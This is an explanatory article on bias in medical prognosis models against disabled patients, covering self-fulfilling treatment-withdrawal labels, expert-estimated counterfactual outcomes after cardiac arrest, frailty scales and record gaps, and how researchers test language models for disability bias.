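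In one example, a hospital wants to spare some people with advanced cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds an accurate model of six-month survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited most. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model then separates longer-lived from shorter-lived patients even more clearly.

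The AUC can also rise when a rule helps some patients, as it would have if the hospital had previously treated nobody. The hospital can't interpret the rise without knowing how doctors treated patients before.

Checking calibration is more informative, but it can also mislead. In the coma example, the model predicted recovery rates of 20% and 32%, and the hospital then observed 0% and 40%, so a check would reveal that something had changed. Many guidelines recommend updating a model when this happens, but here an update would perpetuate the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for patients for whom the treatment made no difference, so a useful model should become less well calibrated once doctors use it.

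These proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. They show that good accuracy after launch can't establish that a model is safe, but they don't estimate how many hospital models do harm. To find out whether a particular model does harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the model and compares the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

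### What experts thought of the patients who died

In the worked example, everyone's true chance of recovery was known. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports a US research group's attempt to estimate that chance for real patients. In the study, 38 international experts reviewed the cases of people who had been in a coma after a cardiac arrest and had died at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022.

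Doctors there withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis at a median of 76 hours after the arrest, and within 37 hours in a quarter of cases. Patients who recovered woke at a median of 47 hours, so more than half of them were still unconscious at 37 hours.

The experts met by video in groups of three or four. They saw each patient's history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to more than 50%. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

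Of the 1,431 patients who died with their potential for recovery uncertain, 913 (63.8%) had at least a 1% chance of recovery in the opinion of at least one expert. Many doctors regard 1% as the level that matters when they decide whether to continue treatment. The median estimate was below 1%, however, and at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more for only 203 patients. For 47.9% of the patients, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%.

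Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where such deaths are rarely questioned. Those who worked at the hospital that had treated the patients were more pessimistic than the rest. When the experts assessed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcomes, no estimate fell below the "good chance" category of 25% to 50%. This shows that the experts could recognise clear recoveries, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy in doubtful cases.

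### Ten ways to fill in a missing label

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) used these estimates in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* to test how much a model's predictions depend on how a developer handles the missing outcomes. They define label indeterminacy as a situation in which some true labels can never be known and every way of estimating them rests on unverifiable assumptions or arbitrary choices. Collecting more records would not help, because no record can show how a patient who died after limited treatment would have fared with full treatment.

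Their data covered 2,676 patients from the same kind of setting. The hospital had continued treatment for 1,026 patients (38.3%) whose outcome was known, and the other 1,650 (61.7%) had died after what the study counts as a withdrawal of treatment. Some of the 1,650 probably died in other ways. In the panel study, 564 of the 1,431 uncertain deaths came from failure of several organs or a further cardiac arrest. The researchers included those deaths because doctors might have quietly held back some treatment. Three experts had assessed each of 1,428 patients in the data.

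The researchers trained ten models of the same type that differed only in how they handled the patients whose treatment had ended. They tested each model on patients with known outcomes, then used it to predict which of the 1,650 other patients had at most a 1% chance of recovery, the level at which doctors might withdraw treatment again.

| How the model dealt with withdrawn patients | AUC for patients with known outcomes | Share of withdrawn patients given at most a 1% chance |
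|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left them out, but gave more weight to treated patients who resembled them | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used each expert's estimate separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the experts' average | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Used the most optimistic expert | 0.926 | 0.6% |
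| Used the experts only where all were on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Used the experts only where all said 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Did the same, and gave more weight to treated patients who resembled withdrawn ones | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The middle column hardly varies, but the last one ranges from 0.6% to 52.0%. A developer who compared the models in the usual way, on patients with known outcomes, would find no good reason to prefer one over another.

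The models also disagreed about individuals. For 323 patients, or 19.6% of those whose treatment had ended, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic expert's estimates predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, these predictions were reversed. Seventy-four patients ranked in the bottom third on one model and the top third on another, so moving all of a model's predictions up or down could not fix the disagreement.

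None of the ten methods has a secure justification. Leaving patients out is valid only if the withdrawal of treatment is unrelated to their condition, which is plainly untrue. Giving more weight to similar treated patients works only if every kind of patient sometimes keeps their treatment and the data include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues report that their data met neither requirement. Doctors never continued treatment for some kinds of patients with clear signs of severe damage, and the data did not include what families said at the bedside.

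Some of the spread comes from smaller choices. The researchers converted each expert's answer to the top of its range, so "trivial chance" became 1% and "very small chance" became 5%. If two experts chose "trivial" and one chose "very small", the average was (1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 2.3%, which is above the 1% line even though two of the three answers were not. This probably helps explain why the models based on averages put so few patients below the line.

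The assumption that every withdrawal of treatment was correct matters most for disability. Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as ubiquitous in biomedical research. But Elmer and colleagues point out that families can reasonably stop treatment even when recovery is possible, for example because they doubt the patient would have an acceptable quality of life. A developer who labels all such patients as unable to recover is treating an opinion about the value of a life as a prediction about whether the patient could have woken up.

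Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers report how they made their labels and which assumptions they could not check. They would also like programs to predict something observable, such as how experts assessed similar patients, and to warn doctors when experts disagree. Expert estimates have problems too, but doctors are less likely to mistake them for fact when they see conflicting opinions.

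### Testing known and unknown outcomes separately

In August 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues proposed a different test for developers to use when the usual one can't distinguish between the models. Their paper, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, drew on records of 2,497 patients from the registry used for the expert panel. The outcomes of 1,068 patients were known, and 726 of these patients had recovered. Outcomes were uncertain for the other 1,429, of whom 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment and 562 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

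The researchers scored every model on two groups of patients. For patients with known outcomes, they calculated the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for recovery, 0 for none). A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. For patients with uncertain outcomes, they measured how far the predictions were, on average, from the experts' estimates.

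They also built a neural network that a developer can steer towards one goal or the other. In training, it tries to minimise

error on known outcomes + λ × squared distance from the experts' estimates on uncertain patients

With λ at 0, the network ignores the experts. A higher λ pulls its predictions for uncertain patients towards theirs. The developer can also give extra weight to known patients who did badly. Three versions show the trade-off:

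| Version of the model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate pull towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong pull towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The AUC is almost the same for all three because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten would not change its AUC, but doctors who make decisions near a 1% threshold need the probabilities themselves to be right.

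The version trained only on known outcomes probably gave the uncertain patients much too high a chance of recovery. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and the uncertain patients were far sicker. Two-thirds of them were in the most severe category of coma, compared with 8.7% of those who recovered. By contrast, the version with the strongest pull gave low chances even to patients who recovered, and its Brier score was worse than a prediction of 50% for every patient would have scored.

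Shen and colleagues do not say which version is best, and they caution that agreeing with the experts does not make a version correct. Their two scores at least make the developer's choice visible. The method requires several experts to review each uncertain patient, which few hospitals could do routinely.

### When survival counts as a poor outcome

Patients whose treatment is not limited can also get labels that contain a judgement about disability. Brain injury researchers often want to measure more than survival, so they rate recovery on a scale and divide the scale into "good" and "poor" outcomes.

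Studies of cardiac arrest usually rate outcomes on the Cerebral Performance Category scale, which runs from 1 for normal functioning to 5 for brain death. People in category 3 are conscious but depend on others, and people in category 4 are unresponsive. Many studies count only categories 1 and 2 as good outcomes, so they put a conscious person who needs daily help in the same class as someone who died. Other studies use the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. A score of 4 means the person cannot walk or look after their bodily needs without help.

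A model trained on such a two-way label cannot distinguish living with a disability from dying. Suppose that with an old treatment, 30 of 100 patients recover fully, 10 survive but depend on others, and 60 die. With a new treatment, 30 recover fully, 20 survive but depend on others, and 50 die. Ten more patients survive, but the share of good outcomes is 30% in both cases, so the new treatment shows no benefit when outcomes are labeled this way.

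The problem is worse for people who were already disabled. The German study *EPOS-OHCA* followed 463 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Of the 217 survivors, 70.1% had a favourable outcome, meaning category 1 or 2 on the first scale or 0 to 3 on the Rankin scale. When the researchers excluded people who had been at category 3 or 4, or Rankin 4 or 5, before the arrest, the figure rose to 77.2%. That rise would fit about 20 survivors having been that disabled beforehand, with none of them counted as having a favourable outcome.

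The same would happen to the 45-year-old with the spinal injury if they already depended on daily help. A developer could avoid this by recording each patient's condition before the illness and comparing the outcome with it.

Researchers group severe disability with death for several reasons. Many patients and families care about independence as well as survival. If researchers counted only survival, they would class a patient who survived but never regained consciousness as a success. A single cut-off also makes small studies easier to analyse. These reasons support measuring disability, but a label can do that without merging it with death. A model could instead predict separate probabilities for death, unresponsive survival, survival with dependence and independent survival, so that the patient or family can decide how much each outcome matters.

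Researchers also choose where to place the cut-off. Elmer and colleagues, and later Shen and colleagues, counted category 3 at discharge as a good outcome, although many other researchers call it poor. They reasoned that most such patients continue to improve after leaving hospital. That reason concerns future recovery and doesn't address the quality of life of people who continue to need help. Both studies still grouped patients who left hospital unresponsive with those who died. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients may have recovered later or been conscious without anyone noticing.

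Many models learn from labels of this kind. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict outcomes including "good neurological prognosis". One example is the model in *Prediction of Neurologically Intact Survival in Cardiac Arrest Patients* (Seo, Yi and colleagues, 2021). A yes-or-no label for neurologically intact survival puts survivors with brain damage in the same category as people who died. Shen and colleagues list newer models of neurological outcome by Kawai and colleagues, Niu and colleagues, and Kasturi and colleagues, and write that such models typically learn from observed hospital outcomes. Those outcomes can include deaths after doctors withdrew treatment, so a single label may reflect both a doctor's prognosis and a researcher's cut-off for a poor outcome.

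### Treatment limits for people who already have a disability

The cardiac-arrest studies concern people with new brain injuries and provide little information about patients who were already disabled. Shen and colleagues did not include earlier disability as an input to their models, and they excluded 337 patients whose treatment ended for non-neurological reasons, such as an advance directive or a do-not-resuscitate order. If doctors had placed such an order because of a long-standing disability, the patient would not be in the data.

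The best evidence on disabled patients comes from the first wave of Covid-19 in Britain. Baksh, Pape and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding inequalities in COVID-19 outcomes following hospital admission*, compared 506 hospital patients with intellectual disabilities with 1,518 other patients of the same age group, sex and ethnicity:

| | With intellectual disability | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Needed oxygen on admission | 35.1% | 28.9% |
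| Non-invasive breathing support | 12.3% | 16.9% |
| Breathing tube | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Intensive care | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Died | 29.2% | 18.8% |

The patients with intellectual disabilities were sicker on arrival by some measures but received less intensive treatment. After adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, Down syndrome and severity on admission, the researchers found that these patients were 37% less likely to get non-invasive breathing support, 40% less likely to get a breathing tube and 50% less likely to enter intensive care.

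The reason is not clear from the study. Doctors may have judged that some patients would not survive intensive care or could not tolerate it, and hospital records from those months had many gaps. Frailty scores may also have influenced treatment. The average recorded score was 5.1 for patients with intellectual disabilities and 3.6 for the others, and NICE had briefly told doctors to question whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or more. The lack of treatment did not account for all the extra deaths, because the higher risk of death remained after the researchers adjusted for the treatments patients had received.

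Other studies do not show the same gap. In British Columbia, *COVID‐19 Vaccination and Health Outcomes Among Adults With an Intellectual Disability* found that 3.0% of people with an intellectual disability who caught Covid-19 went to intensive care, compared with 1.9% of others. The people with intellectual disabilities were also more likely to need hospital treatment (10.9% against 6.2%). Dividing the intensive care rates by the hospital rates suggests that about 27% of hospital patients with intellectual disabilities reached intensive care, compared with 31% of the others. This rough calculation ignores age and severity, but it indicates a much smaller difference than in Britain.

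In *Intellectually disabled patients' intensive care admission characteristics*, a study of a single intensive care unit, patients with intellectual disabilities were more severely ill than the comparison patients and more likely to be on a ventilator, but no more likely to die. This is encouraging about what intensive care can achieve for them. However, because the study included only admitted patients, it provides no information about people whom doctors never admitted.

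*'An adrenaline-fueled emergency'* (Roberts, Ditzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that do-not-resuscitate orders were in place in almost two-thirds of deaths of people with a learning disability in England. That share is high, but an order may be entirely right for someone who is dying, because restarting the heart works for only 11% to 18% of adults and can cause further injury. The two-thirds figure comes from a national programme that reviews deaths. Its latest report, *Learning from Lives and Deaths* (Yu, Ditzel and colleagues), covers 11,687 reviews of adults who died from 2021 to 2024. Because the programme covers only people who died, its data can't show how many others had an order and survived.

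Some do-not-resuscitate orders were probably improper. During the pandemic, some services reportedly issued "blanket" orders for whole groups without assessing each person. The National Health Service wrote to healthcare providers in 2020, 2021 and 2023 to remind them that a learning disability or autism must not be the sole reason for an order. One patient whose death Roberts and colleagues examined had complained that doctors made an order without asking, and added, "I have made it clear that I want to be resuscitated".

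The national figures can't establish how often this happens. Learning Disability Today reports that in 2021, reviewers judged that staff had followed the correct process in just 60% of deaths. The other 40% includes cases with too little information to judge, which made up around a third of all the deaths reviewed, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *People with a Learning Disability and Autistic People* (2022). That leaves fewer than one in ten deaths in which reviewers found a definite fault. An order can also be unjustified even if staff completed the form correctly.

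The evidence about the doctors' reasons is mostly testimony. In *The challenges in monitoring and preventing patient safety incidents*, a 2014 study of English hospitals, some carers and nurses said that staff had based do-not-resuscitate orders on assumptions about the quality of life of patients with intellectual disabilities. Carers described similar assumptions behind decisions about active treatment. Doctors treated some patients only because the carers insisted, and patients who might otherwise have died went home. These cases offer evidence that records usually lack, but they depend on the carers' accounts, and nobody counted them. The disability charity Mencap called such assumptions "unacceptable" in its response to an official review of these orders.

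An order not to resuscitate should apply only if the patient's heart or breathing stops. Roberts and colleagues cite research in which some health professionals wrongly believed that such an order also meant withdrawing other treatments. Because of this mistake, a patient with an order might not get intensive care for pneumonia.

No study described here has trained a model on disabled patients' records and shown that past limits on treatment lowered its forecasts for them, so the bias in such models is inferred. The British study supports the premise that disabled patients sometimes get less treatment than others who are about as ill, and testimony supports the claim that opinions about quality of life are one reason. If some of these patients would have survived with full treatment, a model trained on their deaths will underestimate the survival of similar patients, as in the worked example.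 Nobody has measured the size of this error, and it could be small in hospitals that rarely limit treatment because of a disability.

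## When a lower predicted survival is a fact, an error or a value judgement

A model that predicts worse survival for a disabled patient may be right. In *The Intellectual Disability Frailty Index Predicts 10‐Year Mortality Within the HA‐ID Cohort*, Van Maurik, Böhmer and colleagues (2026) followed Dutch adults with intellectual disabilities who were 50 or older at the start. Over roughly ten years, 101 of 131 people with Down syndrome died (77%), compared with 300 of 684 people known not to have it (44%). These figures are not adjusted for age or other illnesses, but a model that predicted equal survival for both groups would probably be wrong.

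### Four reasons for a higher predicted risk

A disabled patient may get a worse prediction than an otherwise similar patient for any of four reasons:

- True causal risk: the disability, or the condition behind it, makes death more likely even when the patient's care is as good as anyone else's.
- Risk caused by worse care: the patient really is more likely to die, but only because of something like a late diagnosis or withheld treatment. Better care would remove this risk.
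- Measurement error: the model overestimates the patient's risk because its data misdescribe the patient or include too few similar people.
- A value judgement recorded as an outcome: the label counts something other than death, such as needing daily help, as a failure, so the prediction is not a forecast of survival at all.

All four can affect the same prediction. In this invented example, every nondisabled survivor goes home independent:

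| | Risk | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled patient, good care | 10% | |
| Disabled patient, equally good care | 13% | True causal risk |
| Disabled patient, the care they actually get | 17% | Worse care |
| Model's prediction of death | 22% | Measurement error |
| Model's prediction of "death or dependence" | 40% | Value judgement |

The gap is 30 percentage points (40 − 10), made up of 3 + 4 + 5 + 18. Only 3 of those points come from the disability's own effect on survival.

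A calibration check compares the predicted 22% with the observed 17%, so it can reveal the measurement error. It cannot detect the 4-point difference between the 17% and the 13%, because hospital records show only what happened under the care patients received. That difference includes deaths after doctors withdrew treatment because of a disability.

The hospital should choose the figure that suits the decision. Nurses deciding whom to watch closely should use 17%, because that is the patient's actual risk on their ward. If a triage team ranked patients by the same figure, it would be using the hospital's own poor care as a reason to give the patient even less care.

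### Thin data, past treatment and signs of frailty

Binkley and colleagues describe three reasons predictions for disabled patients can be wrong: the data include few disabled people, doctors have denied them treatment in the past, and common signs of frailty can be misleading. Denying treatment is a form of worse care. The resulting deaths are real, but it is a mistake to attribute them to the disability. The other two problems cause measurement error.

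A model's errors for a small group of patients are easy to miss in the overall average. If 2% of patients have a disability and a model overestimates their risk by 10 percentage points, the average prediction across all patients rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

Developers sometimes leave disabled people out of a model's data on purpose. Bergstresser (2021), in *Disability and the Emergence of Digital Barriers to Health Screening*, examines a model that predicts patients' risk of catching a bowel infection in hospital. For the University of Michigan's version, the developers excluded 3,817 visits by psychiatric inpatients because their unit was physically separate from the rest of the hospital. Separation could well affect how an infection spreads, but the developers did not list the exclusion among the study's limitations, so a hospital might wrongly assume that the model suited all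 adult inpatients.

Frailty is a loss of the body's reserves, usually with age, that makes illness or surgery harder to survive. One common definition uses five signs: weight loss, weak grip, exhaustion, slow walking and low activity. A person with three or more is frail, and one with one or two is "pre-frail". *Comparing two frailty concepts among older people with intellectual disabilities* (Schoufour, Echteld and Evenhuis, 2016) applied an adapted version to 1,050 people from the same Dutch cohort. It classed anyone in a wheelchair as both slow and inactive, so a wheelchair user who also felt tired would count as frail.

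Other studies have similar rules. In *The Framingham risk score is associated with incident frailty, or is it?*, people who could not walk counted as slow, and people who could not do a grip test for health reasons counted as weak. In *Association between in-hospital frailty and health-related quality of life after stroke*, patients got a point for any test they were unable to do, but no point if the result was missing. A patient with a paralysed hand could therefore get a point or not, depending on whether the assessor wrote "unable" or left the box empty.

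Schoufour and colleagues compared the five signs with an index of 51 health problems they had designed for people with intellectual disabilities. The score is the share of those problems a person has, so someone with 12 of the 51 scores 0.24. Only 29% of participants had results for all five signs, while 94% had enough data for the index. The index was also better at predicting death within five years, with an area under the curve of 0.78 compared with 0.64.

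People classed as frail by the five signs died at 4.2 times the rate of those who were not. Adjusting for motor disability lowered that ratio to 2.3, so much of what the signs detected was probably the disability itself. The same adjustment lowered the ratio for the index only from 10.3 to 8.5. This comparison may make the index look better than it is, because the researchers built the index with data from the same people.

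Mobility is still relevant to prognosis, because participants who depended on a wheelchair were about four times as likely to die during the study as those who walked unaided. The researchers suggest that a lifelong impairment is a weaker predictor of death than one that develops in old age, so a model needs data on how long a person has had the impairment.

Using the wrong frailty scale in triage could have serious effects. *An update of the reported effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a 2021 study by Festen and colleagues of 982 people with intellectual disabilities. The Clinical Frailty Scale would have wrongly classed 74.9% of them as too frail to have a good chance of survival, judged against a specialised frailty index that predicted deaths better.

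South Africa's intensive care guideline also used the scale and later added the same exemptions as NICE, including one for people with learning disabilities. But *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa* points out that South Africans often use "learning disabilities" to mean something other than intellectual disability, so staff might still have applied the scale to people with intellectual disabilities.

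### How health records capture disability, or miss it

To tell a true risk from an error, a developer has to know which patients have a disability and when it began. The records often don't contain this information.

*Silence in the EHR* (Morris and Kho, 2014) examined the records of 81 patients at a Chicago hospital whose voice boxes had been removed. None could produce a natural voice, but only 29 (36%) had a diagnosis code for a communication problem. Another 22 (27%) had neither a code nor any note about how they communicated. Staff used 39 different terms for the same condition, and 14% of their descriptions called the patient's communication normal. The records of the 45-year-old with the spinal injury could easily omit that he or she does not speak.

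Researchers who rely on codes may then count disabled people as nondisabled. In *Retrospective cohort study measuring the disparities in post-COVID conditions*, patients without a disability code went into the "no disability" group. A similar rule for speech would have put 52 of the 81 Chicago patients in that group. If doctors mostly enter codes for their sickest disabled patients, the recorded group will have a higher death rate than disabled people in general, so disability will look more dangerous than it is.

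*Identifying people with a learning disability* found 26 people in an English city of 500,000 whose family doctors had coded them as having Down syndrome but had not put them on the practice's learning disability register.

Asking patients directly avoids some of these gaps, but who is identified as disabled depends on the questions and the cut-off used. Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, analysed answers from 2,164 working-age Americans who reported a disability or a condition that affected their daily activities. The six yes-or-no questions in most federal surveys, on matters such as seeing, walking and dressing, missed 19.5% of them. An international set of six questions missed 43.1% with its recommended cut-off of "a lot of difficulty", but only 4.4% when "some difficulty" was enough. People with mental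 illness or chronic illness were the most likely to be missed. A person with good equipment and support may also truthfully report no difficulty.

Counting people by whether they identify as having a disability gives yet another total. In *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness*, 340 people with impairments identified as having a disability and 476 did not. The six federal questions would have missed 39.2% of the 340.

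A single yes-or-no field for disability is a poor solution, however broad the definition. Ne'eman (2026), in *Disability Diagnoses Identified by the American Community Survey 6-Question Sequence*, studied 13,341 disabled people and found that each of the six questions identified people with a mixture of diagnoses. He recommends choosing subgroups that suit the research question. The developer of a pneumonia model, for example, would want to know about weak breathing muscles but would have little use for a category that combined them with blindness.

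American record systems now have a place for disability status. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists it among the items in a national data standard. That standard became the baseline for certified record software on 1 January 2026, according to *HTI-1 Final Rule*, a summary from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. But in October 2026, Oshita, Studts and colleagues reported in *Implementation of Communication Disability Documentation and Accommodations in Primary Care* that most health systems still did not routinely record communication disabilities.

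The physician Tara Lagu gave one reason at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Health Disparities in the Medical Record and Disability Determinations* (2024). A hospital that collects the data may expose gaps in its care and look worse than hospitals that don't. Collecting the data seems manageable. *Identifying Accessibility Requests for Patients With Disabilities* reports that when a university eye clinic began asking patients about access needs, the answers were missing for 25.3% of visits in the first three months and for under 1% after that.

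### Three patients

Suppose a model predicts a 25% risk of dying from pneumonia for the 45-year-old with the spinal injury and 15% for the patient without a disability. The injury may cause some of this gap, because a high spinal injury weakens the muscles used for coughing. Some may be measurement error, if the model treats the home ventilator as emergency treatment or, like the SOFA score, counts not speaking as a sign of brain failure.

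The developer could enter both details as the patient's usual state, see whether the prediction falls, and then compare both predictions with the outcomes of other people who use ventilators at home to see which was more accurate. To separate true risk from the effects of worse care, researchers would need death rates for people with similar injuries who had full treatment and a reliable way to communicate with staff. Communication can affect safety, and Oshita and colleagues cite research in which patients with communication disabilities had more adverse events in hospital. The developer should also check whether any survivors are labelled as failures.

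A baby with Down syndrome may need surgery for a hole between the chambers of the heart. In a Korean national study, *Long-Term Observational Outcomes after Total Correction of Congenital Heart Disease*, children with and without Down syndrome were about equally likely to die in hospital after heart surgery, but later deaths were more common among those with Down syndrome (8.1% compared with 3.6%). At one hospital in Pakistan, *Major Septal Defects* found that the odds of death were 6.2 times as high for babies with Down syndrome as for those without. But that study had only 61 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 27.

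A model trained on hospital deaths in Korea would therefore predict about the same chance of survival for this baby as for another baby with the same defect. A model trained on later deaths, or on the Pakistani records, would predict a lower chance. The difference between the countries might be due to care, but the Pakistani study covered fewer types of defect, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

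One possible biological cause is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which affected 26.9% of the Korean children with Down syndrome after surgery and 7.0% of the others. To find out how much of the risk is causal, researchers would need each child's type of defect, lung pressure before surgery, and dates of diagnosis, referral and operation. Lung pressure can rise while a child waits for surgery, so if doctors refer children with Down syndrome later, adjusting for it would hide the harm done by the delay. Delay is not an obvious explanation in Pakistan, where the babies with Down syndrome had surgery at a median age of 7 months and the others at 23 months.

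The third patient has been paralysed from the waist down for twenty years and is considering elective gallbladder surgery. Paralysis does raise some surgical risks, such as pressure sores. But a model that used walking speed and daily steps would count both as signs of frailty, even if the patient were very fit. It might also count operations from the time of the injury as evidence of poor health now. Some hospitals may use a shorter index instead. *The Prognostic and Discriminatory Utility of the Clinical Frailty Scale* describes one with five items from routine records, validated mainly in surgical patients. Such an index can also misclassify disability as frailty if one of its items measures dependence on others.

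For a patient with multiple sclerosis, losing the ability to walk might be part of a continuing decline and a better guide to risk. Very little is known about frailty in people severely disabled by the disease, according to *Frailty among people with multiple sclerosis who are wheelchair users* (Zanotto, Rice and Sosnoff, 2022).

The most useful data would be complication rates after the same operation among wheelchair users, with stable and progressive conditions reported separately. A fitness test that uses the arms could replace walking speed. Researchers would also need to know whom surgeons had turned away, since hospital data include only patients who had the operation.

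This patient might have received worse care even before meeting a surgeon. Lagu telephoned 256 specialist practices about a fictional patient in a wheelchair, and about 22% would not make an appointment. A patient who is refused appointments may have more advanced disease by the time they see a surgeon. Having fewer appointments could also lead a model that treats frequent visits as a sign of illness to underestimate the patient's risk, so errors can lower a predicted risk as well as raise it.

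Binkley and colleagues warn that if a model exaggerates a patient's risk, surgeons may withhold a useful operation and insurers may refuse to pay for it. The patient may never learn that a model made a prediction.

### Removing disability, keeping it or building a separate model

If a developer removed disability from the inputs, the model could not directly penalise anyone for being recorded as disabled, and patients who prefer not to disclose a disability, a group Vogt mentions, would not have to. But the data would still include walking speed, equipment and past operations, and the model would lack the information needed to interpret them.

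Suppose 200 patients cannot walk. Half have used a wheelchair for years and have a 5% risk of death. Illness has just left the other half unable to walk, and their risk is 25%. If the disability field is deleted to avoid overstating disabled patients' risk, a model that cannot otherwise distinguish the groups will predict 15% for everyone. That triples the apparent risk for the long-term wheelchair users and understates the risk for the others.

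Keeping disability as an input lets the model make the distinction. Vogt's review favours this approach, known as "fairness through awareness", because developers need the information to measure and correct bias. The main objection is that the model will also treat deaths caused by worse care as an effect of the disability. Incomplete records add to this problem. The input should therefore describe what a patient can usually do and how long that has been the case, which a general "disabled" field cannot.

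Binkley and colleagues propose building models for disabled patients through transfer learning, in which developers first train a model on the general population and then adjust it with a smaller set of disabled patients' records. They would identify those patients by asking them or by using indicators such as access needs. Vogt also criticises developers for assuming that one model suits all patients. The Dutch frailty index is the best evidence for a specialised tool, though part of its advantage may come from covering more aspects of health than the five signs do.

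The main difficulty with specialised models for disabled patients is small sample sizes. If 20 of 200 patients die, the estimated risk is 10%, but the true risk could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%, and splitting the 200 by type of disability would widen that range. A person with two disabilities might not fit the model for either one. A model trained on disabled patients' records could also reproduce past denials of treatment more faithfully than a general model would.

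The best of the three options probably depends on the disability and the decision. For intellectual disability, where mobility and self-care have had a different meaning since early life, a separate model seems worthwhile if there are enough records. For a long-standing spinal injury, detailed inputs in a general model may be enough. None of the three options would correct an outcome label that counts dependence as failure.

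A hospital could train all three versions and compare their calibration among disabled patients who received full treatment. It would need to identify those patients, so it should record disability even if the model it chooses doesn't use it.

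## What tests of language models show about disabled patients

Unlike most prognosis models, which learn from an outcome that someone chose and recorded, language models learn mainly from text. They can reproduce low opinions of disabled people's lives from that text even if no developer chose an outcome that reflected such opinions. Researchers have found that some language models give poor or stereotyped answers about disability, but no known study has tested whether a model would deny a disabled patient a treatment that it would recommend for someone else.

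### Learning from text and from human feedback

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, with the actual next word as the label. If "ventilator-dependent" is soon followed by "poor quality of life" in many notes about people with spinal injuries, a model that predicts those notes well has learned to connect the two. Medical papers can teach a similar association, for example by counting survivors who need daily help as poor outcomes. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) cites research in which language models adopted a "default persona" that often matched able-bodied norms.

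Developers then usually adjust the model with human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If most raters think that life on a ventilator is barely worth living, they may prefer answers that agree, even though nobody asked them to judge the value of anyone's life.

A fairly small number of human decisions can change a model's priorities. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people about which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, then matched 77% of other choices by the same people, up from 58% before training. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, but not in disability. If people's choices had disadvantaged disabled patients, the same training would probably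 have taught the models to disadvantage them too.

### The paired vignette test

A paired vignette test gives a model two patient descriptions that differ in only one detail and compares its answers. The pair could be the two 45-year-olds with pneumonia, described identically except for the spinal injury. Suppose a model recommends intensive care in 90 of 100 runs without the injury and in 70 of 100 runs with it. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the added words caused it. Hospital records can't isolate the effect of one detail this way, because real patients differ in many ways at once.

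The gap would not prove prejudice, since the injury may be a medical reason for different care. A tester could deal with this by stating that both patients have the same chance of survival. Identical answers are not always fair either. For example, advising the nurse to ask both patients to describe their pain aloud would not help the patient who does not speak.

Extra words can also change a model's answer regardless of their meaning. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, GPT-4o mini rated the urgency of 220 emergency visits with and without an added sentence about the patient's circumstances. For some topics, the rating moved in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. A tester who adds a spinal injury to one patient description should therefore add a neutral sentence to the description it is compared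 with.

Some models also change their answers when the description stays the same. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten models five times on the same cases. One model gave the same rating all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so the researchers left it out of their bias tests.

Even a careful test of this kind uses invented or edited cases. It can't show how often hospital staff would ask a model such a question, or whether they would follow the answer.

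### Tests that mention disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) is the largest comparison. It tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 234 ordinary questions and 2,106 versions of them that each mentioned one of nine types of disability. The questions covered six fields, including healthcare. Software scored each answer for positive wording and how favourably it portrayed people, and another language model judged its relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

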